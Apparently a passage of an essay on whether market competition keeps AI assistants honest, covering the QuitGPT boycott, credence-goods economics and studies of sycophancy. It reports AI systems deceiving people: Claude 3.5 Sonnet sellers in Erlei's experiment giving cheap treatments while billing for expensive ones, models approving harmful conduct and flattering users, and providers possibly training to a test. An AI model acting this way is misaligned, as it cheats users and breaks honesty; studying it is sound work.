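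Leaving is different when a company bundles its assistant into products people already use. Google has put Gemini into its search engine, Gmail, Google Docs and Android, and Microsoft has put Copilot into Windows and Office. A dissatisfied user can open another assistant, but the bundled one remains a click away in the program they are using.

Subscriptions also renew automatically, so a customer who does nothing keeps paying. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card data on popular subscription services to show that cancellations jump in months when a bank replaces a customer's card and the customer has to enter the new details to continue. It estimates that obstacles to canceling, including inattention, roughly double sellers' revenues on average. If the same holds for AI, some customers counted as retained are no longer actively choosing their assistant. The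 low retention of AI customers is more striking given that subscriptions renew automatically.

### The QuitGPT boycott

In early 2026, many people left ChatGPT at the same time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and at the end of February OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the contract at up to $200 million. An online campaign, QuitGPT, urged people to cancel their subscriptions.

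App-analytics firms estimate how often people install and delete apps. These estimates are a better guide to the response than a campaign's count of its own supporters, because people can pledge to quit without doing so. Sensor Tower (2026) found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, to almost four times the previous day's number. The average daily change over the previous 30 days had been 9%. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store grew by 775% that Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

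Claude's US downloads rose at the same time, by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. The analytics firm Appfigures found that they passed ChatGPT's for the first time that Saturday. Shivam reports Sensor Tower figures showing Claude ahead from March 1 to March 5. Friday's increase came before most people could have reacted to OpenAI's deal, so Anthropic's refusal probably attracted some users by itself.

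The percentages don't measure how many people left, because uninstalls rose from a low base and ChatGPT had about a billion users. Deleting an app also does not cancel a subscription or stop anyone from using the website.

Part of the shift lasted. In the week of March 9 to 15, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were still about 200% above average. ChatGPT regained the lead in daily downloads after March 5, but by a much smaller margin than before. Claude grew from 60 million monthly users in December 2025 to 245 million in May 2026, and its US users became less likely to leave over time. The Free Press Journal reports that Claude's paid subscribers more than doubled in 2026.

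ChatGPT soon recovered, however. It kept adding paid subscribers quickly, and its browser visits rose from 5.7 billion in January to 5.9 billion in September. Its combined browser and app visits reached a record that month. The boycott seems to have helped Claude more than it hurt ChatGPT.

Even Claude's gain had other causes. Anthropic released new tools for programmers and office workers in January. In February, it ran Super Bowl ads in which it promised that Claude would never carry ads, just as ChatGPT was starting to. About a third of Claude's new monthly users between December and May were in India, where a dispute with the US military is a less obvious reason to switch assistants.

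The people who left ChatGPT were objecting to a contract. News of the deal reached everyone on the same weekend, so they could join the boycott without comparing answers or catching ChatGPT in a falsehood. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT's Market Share Dips Below 50% For First Time* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's conclusion that trust in a brand and agreement with users' values matter alongside product quality. The boycott supports that conclusion and shows that users can leave quickly when they have a clear reason. It is much weaker evidence that they would leave over dishonest answers, which reach people one at a time and often go unnoticed. OpenAI could have met the campaign's main objection by giving up the contract, without changing how ChatGPT answers questions.

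## How well users can tell which assistant is trustworthy

The freedom to leave a bad assistant helps only users who know it is bad. In the earlier inequality, *n* is the fraction of users who notice a bad practice, and it depends on the kind of quality the practice damages.

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which buyers can judge before they buy, from experience qualities, which they can judge only after using the product. The fit of a jacket is a search quality, and the taste of a wine is an experience quality. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

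Car repair is the usual example of a service that buyers struggle to judge even after they receive it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a customer whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. The mechanic can therefore do more work than the car needs (overtreatment), or do the small job and bill for the large one (overcharging). Doing too little (undertreatment) is easier to catch if the car still won't start. Buyers who know more seem to fare better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

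An AI assistant has qualities of all three kinds.

| Trait | Kind of quality | How a user could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Search | Try the free version for a minute |
| Accuracy in writing code | Mostly experience | Run the program, though a security hole may stay hidden |
| Candor, including admitting what it does not know | Mostly credence | Check each answer elsewhere, which defeats much of the purpose of asking |
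| Privacy | Credence, except for the written policy | Read the policy, without seeing whether the company follows it |
| Hidden loyalties, meaning a concealed tilt toward someone else's interests | Credence | Compare answers across many users, which no single user can do |

Which answers a user can judge depends partly on what the user knows. A doctor can judge an answer about drug doses that a patient has to take on faith. A user who gets conflicting answers from two assistants knows that at least one is wrong, but not which, and two assistants that agree may be making the same mistake.

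People also tend to judge an assistant's hidden qualities by its visible ones. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens et al., 2026) separates performance trust, the belief that a system works well, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. People infer both competence and morality from small cues, so they can trust a system that doesn't deserve it or fail to trust one that does. Trust drops quickly after visible mistakes, especially on tasks that look easy. Providers therefore have good reason to fix the errors that users will notice, and doing so may also earn them a reputation for honesty.

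### How the better seller can lose

When buyers cannot judge quality, sellers of better products may go out of business. George Akerlof worked this out in 1970 for used cars, where sellers know which cars are "lemons" and buyers do not. The same thing could happen to AI assistants if users cannot tell which ones are trustworthy.

Suppose careful providers check their assistants' answers and careless ones don't. Serving a user costs a careful provider $22 a month and a careless one $5. Users would pay up to $30 for a careful assistant and up to $10 for a careless one, so both kinds of provider could make a profit if users could tell them apart. But they can't, before or after subscribing. If they know only that half of all assistants are careful, an assistant picked at random is worth

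½ · $30 + ½ · $10 = $20

to them, and they will pay no more than that. A careful provider would lose $2 a month on each user at that price, so it stops selling or stops checking. Users then work out that only careless assistants remain and pay at most $10, which still leaves the careless providers a profit. The careful assistant has disappeared, although it was worth $8 a month more to users than it cost to provide.

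Careful providers can cover their costs when at least 60% of assistants are careful, because users will pay up to 10 + 20*q* dollars a month if a fraction *q* of assistants is careful. Even then, a careful provider that charges $22 only breaks even, and it could earn $17 a month per user at the same price by quietly dropping its checks.

### Learning from results

The example assumes that users learn nothing from using an assistant, but they can learn about many of its qualities. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people choose partners when they can see results, in three experiments with 975 people in the UK and the US. In each round, a "selector" received 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could keep the points or give them to one candidate, in which case they tripled to 30 and the candidate decided how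 many to return. Before choosing, the selector could send both candidates the same question and read their replies. The pairs of candidates changed every round and everyone was anonymous, so selectors could learn how a kind of candidate behaved but could not build a relationship with any one candidate. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the rules but no advice on how to play.

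In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average, against 11.4 for the human candidates, and kept their promises more reliably. Selectors could have recognized the bots by their messages, which were more than twice as long. Always picking the longer reply would have selected a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. But without labels, selectors chose people in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. They expected similar returns from both, 12.8 points from people and 13.7 from bots. Jiang and colleagues' model of the learning process suggests that selectors mixed up the two groups, so a generous bot raised their opinion of people and a stingy person lowered their opinion of bots.

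In the second experiment, some selectors saw icons labeling the bots. At first this hurt the bots. In the first two rounds, these selectors chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%, even though they did not expect bots to return less. In the second half of the ten rounds, the preference reversed, to 54% for bots and 39% for people. The third experiment, which ran for 18 rounds, found the same reversal. Selectors who saw no labels also came to prefer bots, choosing them 50% of the time and people 41% in the second half, so labels are not necessary for learning. But these selectors also became more likely to keep their points rather than trust anyone, especially if their expectations had been wrong.

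People overcame a prejudice to move toward the partner that treated them better. The human candidates did not become more generous in response, and in the second experiment they returned fewer points as the game went on, which made up for the selectors they lost. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this was partly because candidates had no individual reputations. A person who returned more improved the reputation of human candidates in general but gave up the extra points alone. Companies with well-known brands have this problem only to the extent that users judge "AI" as a whole.

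The learning depended on unusually good feedback. At the end of each round, selectors immediately saw what both candidates, including the one they had rejected, had decided to return. The returns were in points that meant the same for every candidate, and in the labelled groups selectors knew which kind of partner was responsible. By contrast, someone who asks an assistant whether to refinance a mortgage may wait years for the result, which will depend on interest rates as well as the advice, and never finds out how a rival's advice would have turned out. Programming comes closest to the experiment, because the code either runs or doesn't, and users can easily give another assistant the same task. That may be one reason Claude does much better in coding than in the market as a whole.

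### When results teach little

Competition can sometimes keep sellers honest even in a credence market. If a mechanic posts prices that bring the same profit on a big repair as on a small one, the mechanic gains nothing by recommending the wrong repair, and customers who understand this will prefer that garage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that this works when customers are alike, when it is impractical to get the diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another, and when either customers can verify what the seller did or the law makes the seller liable for solving the problem.

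AI subscriptions don't have prices of this kind. A flat monthly fee gives the provider a reason to use too little computing on a hard question, and a per-word charge gives it a reason to write longer answers than the user needs. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) is more pessimistic than Dulleck and Kerschbamer. In Chiu and Karni's model, customers differ in patience and in how much they mind searching, sellers can't observe either difference, and there is no equilibrium without fraud.

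*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested markets for such goods with 936 people. Making sellers liable greatly improved the outcome, while letting buyers verify what they had received helped little, if at all. Letting buyers recognize sellers from earlier dealings also made little difference. When buyers could choose among sellers, prices fell and trade reached its maximum, but without liability the market became no more efficient, because sellers often provided too little. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation raised efficiency and competition raised it further. The experiments differed in design, but the contrast is what you would expect if choice improves the qualities that buyers can judge afterward and does much less for the rest.

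Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put AI sellers into a market of this kind, with four sellers competing for four buyers. Each buyer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and didn't know which. A solution was worth 10 to the buyer. The seller knew the problem and could choose a treatment that cost 6 and solved both kinds, or one that cost 2 and solved only the small kind. Buyers saw the sellers' prices and could approach one seller or stay out and keep 1.6. They met each group of sellers only once and saw the results at the end, so they could not learn from experience.

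Erlei compared markets under three conditions. With no rules, sellers could give either treatment and charge either price. Under verifiability, they had to charge the price of the treatment they gave. Under liability, they had to solve the problem, though they could still overcharge. The AI sellers ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an instruction to maximize the seller's earnings. One version had only the instructions, the second also had data from earlier simulated markets between AIs, and the third also had data from the earlier market between people. The ranges in the table cover these three versions.

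| Rules | Share of possible gains achieved, human sellers | Share achieved, AI sellers | Four buyers' combined earnings, human sellers | Combined earnings, AI sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37–38% | 7.4 | −0.8 to 3.6 |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39–43% | 8.6 | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| Liability | 84% | 83–84% | 10.1 | 7.6 to 13.7 |

Without liability, four buyers facing AI sellers earned less together than the 6.4 they would have earned by all staying out of the market. Buyers were already cautious about AI sellers. With no rules, 44% to 50% approached one, compared with 66% who approached a human seller. Their caution was justified, since the AI sellers always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Most human sellers were honest, although about 30% meant to cheat at least one buyer.

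The verifiability condition shows that reassuring prices can mislead buyers. The AI seller with data from the human market charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, a profit of 2 on each. Human sellers often set equal profits, and buyers can reasonably infer that such a seller has no motive to cheat. This AI seller was approached by 67% of buyers, about the same as for human sellers, but it gave every buyer the cheap treatment. The data had made the model's prices more like people's but had not made its treatments more honest.

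In a further experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective, and 610 buyers then chose among the sellers. When buyers could not see the objectives and there were no other rules, 53% chose an AI that maximized the seller's earnings and 20% chose one that maximized the combined earnings of seller and buyer. The first AI charged less for the expensive treatment, 5 instead of 8, but buyers who paid 5 got a solution only half the time, so their average gain was zero. The second AI charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, so a buyer whom it treated and charged honestly would gain 4 on average. When buyers could see the objectives, the first AI's share fell to 11%, the second's rose to 58%, and the market achieved 74% of the possible gains instead of 52%.

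So buyers will choose a trustworthy AI over a cheaper one if they know which is which. In the experiment they knew, because the researcher ran the market and displayed the AIs' real objectives. A company can publish the instructions its assistant follows, but users have to trust that the company has published all of them. Erlei accepts that some regulation may be necessary for such disclosures to be more than "cheap talk". All of these results come from a single older model, so newer assistants may behave differently. But in simulations where AIs were both buyers and sellers, sellers chose to cheat under all three sets of rules even when they had no stated objective.

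### What users believe about real assistants

In Zou's June 2026 survey, users ranked assistants they can choose in real life. Among respondents who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, 66% put Claude above Gemini, and 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini. Market shares run in almost the opposite order, with Claude a distant third.

Zou also compared users with people who had heard of an assistant but didn't use it. Among these non-users, 41% placed Claude among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. Of Claude's users, 76% ranked it in their top three. Zou concludes that smaller providers have to earn trust through use, while big ones get it from their names. That may be right about Claude, but about 78% of ChatGPT's users also ranked it in their top three, 24 points more than its non-users and about the same as for Claude.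 The survey took place at one time, so, as Zou acknowledges, it cannot show whether using an assistant makes people trust it or whether people choose the assistants they already trust.

It is also unclear what this trust is based on. Zou describes it as a belief about which provider will handle sensitive information responsibly, but users learn almost nothing about that from using an assistant. If trust really grows with use, it is probably because the answers are good, and users then extend that trust to privacy, which they cannot observe. Satisfaction is no better a guide to hidden differences. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, users of Claude, ChatGPT and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek were about equally satisfied, although the providers have very different resources.

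Users care about qualities they cannot check. Zou asked each respondent to make six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans that differed in cost and in how they handled data. On average, respondents would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review. Hypothetical choices can overstate what people would really pay, but the order of the three amounts is still informative. This willingness to pay also gives companies a reason to lie, because a company that falsely promised to keep human reviewers out of its users' conversations could charge as much as one that kept the promise.

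Users often don't know things about their assistant that they could look up. More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet about 60% did not know whether their assistant's provider trains on them. Providers often publish this policy, so it is a search quality, meaning one that users can check before choosing. Respondents who knew the policy used 0.34 more of the five protective measures Zou asked about, such as temporary chats and deleting their history. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. These are correlations, and cautious people may be more likely to look up the policy. Publishing information does little for partner choice if most users never see it.

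### Tests, audits and press reports

Users who cannot judge an assistant themselves can rely on someone who can. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) compares this to trusting a hospital. Patients who know nothing about the staff's motives can still have confidence in them because of professional standards, certification and the law. Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argue that users need evidence about both competence and alignment, meaning whether the interests of the assistant and its developer fit the user's own. Evidence of competence is not enough because a competent company may still have aims that conflict with its users'. They argue that the evidence should come from the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside oversight.

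Independent testers can see things that no single user can. They can ask several assistants thousands of questions with known answers, including some where the honest reply is "I don't know", and publish how often each one bluffs. People can then compare the assistants' candor before choosing one. Testers can look for hidden loyalty by asking the same question about a provider's product and a rival's, then comparing the answers. They can measure flattery too, though some users may prefer the assistant that flatters them even after seeing the score.

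Tests will probably miss a loyalty that appears only on one rare topic. A provider can also train its assistant to do well on a well-known test without improving it elsewhere, or change the assistant soon after the results appear. Outside testers can examine only the assistant's answers, not what the company does with users' conversations.

An auditor with access to the company can also check who can read stored conversations, whether deleted user data is really gone, and whether the company ran the safety tests it says it ran. Illinois and California both passed laws on AI audits in 2026. How much such laws help users choose depends on what the auditor has to check and publish. An audit of a company's precautions against catastrophic accidents may benefit everyone, but it wouldn't show users whether the assistant slants its advice. An audit of data handling would address what Zou's respondents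 valued most, but neither audit would show whether a particular answer is candid.

A pass mark also does little to separate competitors. If every large provider passes, users learn that all of them meet a minimum but get no reason to prefer one over another. Partner choice would need graded results that people can compare. An audit can also shift the credence problem to the auditor, because users can't check the auditor's work any more than the company's, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Liability for false reports would help, much as it did in the experiments.

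Few users know their assistant's training policy, so most are unlikely to read audit reports. They may not need to if journalists and reviewers read the reports and publicize any problems. Some models of competition among AI providers include this kind of media scrutiny. The QuitGPT boycott showed that people can respond quickly to a single event that is easy to explain. But reporters usually need a leak, a lawsuit or a striking case to write about, and a slight bias spread over millions of private conversations may never produce one.

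## Whether users prefer assistants that agree with them

Users who notice a bad practice will punish it only if they mind it. The fraction who mind, *m* in the earlier inequality, is probably high for an invented fact or a broken program. Users are less likely to punish sycophancy because many of them enjoy it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But results vary in experiments where people use assistants that agree with them to different degrees, and the two main studies seem to contradict each other.

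### Agreement about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, approve of what a user has done. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum's members had decided in all 2,000 cases that the poster behaved badly, but the models approved of the poster's behavior in 51% of them on average. The models also approved of 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

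Cheng and colleagues' best-known figure, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, seems to be a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. On the advice requests, people approved in 39% of cases, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* puts the individual models 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The average gap of 48 points would mean that the models approved in about 87% of cases, more than twice the human rate. On the forum posts, a Gemini model approved in 18% of cases and a Qwen model, from Alibaba, in 79%. Users who wanted a more critical adviser could therefore have found one if they had known which model to choose.

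Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an AI that either approved or disapproved. Compared with disapproval, approval made people 62% and 43% surer that they were in the right in the imagined conflicts, and 25% surer in the real ones. It reduced their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship by 28%, 21% and 10%, in the same order. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

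Participants nevertheless preferred the approving AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they seem to have taken its agreement as a sign of good judgment rather than knowingly choosing flattery over candor.

The size of the preference depends on the alternative, which in these experiments was an AI that told people they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral condition because they found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. The 13% therefore reflects both the appeal of being told you were right and the unpleasantness of being told you were wrong. In the third experiment, which used live conversations, the approving AI approved about as often as leading commercial models do, so people preferred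 something close to an ordinary assistant over a much harsher one.

The harm also seems smaller when a sycophantic AI is compared with a neutral one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a supplementary study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than people who had talked to a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that some of the gap in their experiments arose because disapproval made people more apologetic.

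### Agreement about decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 US participants each completed 10 of 30 standard tasks from economics, such as splitting money with a stranger, investing savings, estimating a tax bill or deciding how many dull jobs to do for pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided immediately, talked for a few minutes to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talked to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and the reasons for it.

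The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that did than one that did not. If people had followed it, those leaning in opposite directions would have moved further apart. Instead, they moved closer together. The two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot, and the ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in only one, at the 10% level. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the groups to move apart.

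The likely explanation is that even a biased adviser mentions things the user has overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot. With the more sycophantic chatbot, whose arguments were 77% supportive, the two groups ended up about as far apart as they were without a chatbot. Sycophancy pushed people toward their leanings, but the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed this effect.

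After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot's usefulness and enjoyability on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 lower on enjoyability. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, against an average of 65%, though this difference was only marginally significant. Half of the conversations used OpenAI's GPT-4o and half its newer GPT-5.2. The effects of sycophancy were tiny, and the choice of model had effects roughly three times as large. GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher on usefulness and 0.12 higher on enjoyability, and participants wanted it again about 5 percentage points more often.

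Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether the market was moving toward more agreement by sending the standard opening messages for their tasks to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance, and at that rate the average model would need about ten years to match the more sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be near users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. But their comparison counted arguments in a model's first reply about an economic decision, so it would not detect a model that praises a user's conduct in a quarrel or drops a correct answer when the user objects.

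### Where approval levels off

The two studies are compatible if users' approval rises as assistants agree with them more, up to about the present level of agreement, and then stops rising. Cheng and colleagues compared roughly that level with a much lower one, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a higher one.

Naveed and Fain tested the effects of both more and less agreement in one experiment. They made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no added instructions, one had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and two had instructions to agree with the user, mildly or strongly. They randomly assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. People rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version.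 The trust ratings were 3.73 and 4.26. The two versions with instructions to agree did not differ significantly from the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust, which is what you would expect if the ordinary version already agreed with users enough that more agreement no longer raised approval.

The versions that people liked better were much less reliable. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the models' answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with the correct answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the strongly agreeable version 9%. Participants discussed matters of opinion and did not see these errors, so the experiment does not show that they would have knowingly accepted them.

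With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point between the ordinary and agreeable versions. The instructions also changed both the assistant's manner and its willingness to disagree, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge, so it is unclear which of these people disliked in the accuracy-first version. A provider could fix the manner with more tact, but if people disliked the disagreement itself, a candid assistant would be at a competitive disadvantage however politely it spoke.

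The study by Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to a market, because each person tried several assistants before choosing. Five hundred people described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The appeal did not wear off in a longer study, in which people talked to the same kind of AI 12 times over three weeks. People's sense of being understood grew faster with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, even though neither remembered earlier conversations.

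The neutral AI in this choice was less agreeable than an ordinary assistant, because a second model had removed validating language from its replies. The result therefore does not show that people want more agreement than they already get. Some 45% preferred the neutral or the challenging AI, and those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Even if users prefer agreement on average, a more candid assistant could attract a large minority of them.

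| Study | Subject of the conversation | Less agreeable AI | More agreeable AI | How people showed a preference | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Conflicts, imagined or real | Disapproved of the user's conduct | Approved of it | Ratings and stated willingness to return | The approving AI |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | Resembled ChatGPT | Also had to support the user's leaning | Ratings, and a choice that sometimes took effect | The less agreeable AI, by a little |
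| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Put accuracy first | The ordinary model, and two versions told to agree | Ratings | All three over the accuracy-first version |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | Neutral, or challenging | Affirmed the user's views | A hypothetical choice after trying all three | The sycophantic AI (54.6%) |

The evidence for a bliss point near the present level is reasonable for economic decisions and political opinions, but weaker for personal problems, where none of these studies compared an ordinary assistant with a more agreeable one. The kind of task probably matters. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid participants for their decisions, sometimes for a correct answer, so an assistant that only encouraged them could cost them money. Someone describing a quarrel with a sister loses nothing right away by hearing that the sister was wrong. Conlon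 and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity. They cite Rathje and colleagues (2025), who studied four divisive political issues and found that standard models did not change people's attitudes, while models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did.

A bliss point, the level of agreement users like best, would stop providers from competing to be ever more agreeable, but it would also keep assistants at their present level, where they approve of about half of the conduct that the Reddit forum condemned. A provider that made its assistant much more candid would lose about half a point out of five in user ratings, based on Naveed and Fain's study. One that made its assistant too agreeable would lose little at first, since ratings barely change beyond the present level. There does seem to be a limit, because OpenAI withdrew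 an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after it made the model too flattering.

### When users notice the flattery

People seem to like agreement best when it doesn't look like flattery. Sun and Wang (2026), as described by Conlon and Schwardmann, found that people came to trust an AI that agreed with them about self-driving cars without flattering them. When the AI was also very friendly, agreement reduced trust, apparently because it seemed insincere. Competition might therefore lead assistants to stop gushing but keep telling people that their plans are sound. This is an inference, but it fits with participants calling an approving AI "objective".

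*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined how people detect sycophancy for themselves, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum. The easiest clue was praise at the start of a reply. Some users gave ChatGPT ideas that they knew were bad and watched it approve them, and one pretended to be someone else. Others asked the same question in two ways to see whether the answer followed their wording, or gave the same prompt to rivals such as Claude and Gemini. The rivals sometimes criticized what ChatGPT had praised, which exposed sycophancy that people using only one assistant could miss.

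These methods take effort, and users must already be somewhat suspicious to try them. One person discovered the flattery only after relying on it, and then lost all motivation for a project that ChatGPT had encouraged.

Some users left once they noticed. One switched to Grok, pleased that it had been honest enough to call an offensive joke rude. Others stopped using AI for anything personal or learned to skip the compliments. Many changed their settings or wrote standing instructions, for example telling ChatGPT to challenge weak reasoning. Such instructions came up in about 8% of the discussions. They may solve the problem for the person who writes them, but they weaken the pressure on the provider, which keeps the customer and can leave the default unchanged for everyone else. In the inequality, they lower *d*, the fraction of dissatisfied users who leave.

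Other users did not mind. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behavior and 10% expressed positive ones. These figures are rough because they come from matching words against lists, and people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are not typical users. But the positive comments were often specific. People who were isolated, recovering from abuse or struggling with their mental health came to the assistant for validation, which they described as support they could not get elsewhere, and some compared it to a therapist's acceptance.

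### Willingness and ability

Research on how people choose human partners suggests another possible reason for the appeal of agreeable assistants. A good partner must be able to help and also willing to do so, and sometimes people have to choose between the two. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, use a simple model to show when willingness is worth more. Suppose that cooperating costs you *c* per round, that an able partner gives you *A* per round for *s* rounds, and that a willing but less able partner gives you a smaller amount *W* for *r* rounds. If you also cooperate, the willing partner is the better choice when

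*r* · (*W* − *c*) > *s* · (*A* − *c*).

With *A* = 5, *W* = 3 and *c* = 1, the willing partner is better if that relationship lasts more than twice as long as one with the able partner. Someone who plans to cheat benefits only in the first round, so they should always choose the able partner. Choosing the willing partner is therefore a sign that a person intends to cooperate.

People's choices followed this reasoning only in part. In one experiment, 87 students chose between a person who had shared $50 out of $250 and one who had shared $25 out of $50. Although they rated the second person as more moral, 66% chose the first, who was likely to give them more. They then chose between two people who had faced the same decision, and 68% preferred the one who had picked the person who shared half. When 99 other people played for real money, the figures were 69% and 72%. So most people chose the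 partner who was more able to give, but preferred people who had chosen the more willing one. In later experiments in the series, people were more likely to choose willing partners for long relationships than for short ones.

Dhaliwal and colleagues did not study AI, so applying their work to assistants is an inference. An assistant that takes your side resembles a willing partner, and people who talk to it every day may respond to it as they would to a loyal friend. This would explain why people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the sycophantic AI for its understanding rather than the quality of its advice.

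But there are good reasons to doubt that this is the main explanation. Most of Dhaliwal and colleagues' participants chose the able partner when their own payoff was at stake, just as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred the more capable GPT-5.2. Choosing a willing partner also improves your reputation only if others see the choice, and conversations with an assistant are usually private. Most importantly, the generous sharer in the experiment gave up half of a small sum, while a provider gives up nothing when its assistant agrees with a user. Any provider can therefore use agreement to fake willingness, which makes it poor evidence that the provider will put the user's interests first.

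### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which many Reddit users praised or blamed for its warmth, also shows how strongly some people can prefer an assistant. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a source of comfort. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

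The protest is better evidence that people wanted GPT-4o than of why they wanted it. OpenAI had removed it without warning, and some users had built their work around it or disliked the change. But its validating manner was clearly part of the appeal. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues collected, a mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling people in distress that reaching this point was already an achievement. Another user complained about the same habit, saying GPT-4o had convinced people with trivial ideas that they were geniuses.

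Users with strong feelings are also more likely to complain. The protesters had used GPT-4o for months, often for personal matters, and their strong objections persuaded OpenAI to reverse its decision. Users who mildly preferred the new model had little reason to say so. In contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who did not know which model they were using, preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. They were making economic decisions and had spent only minutes with each model, so they had little chance to grow attached to either.

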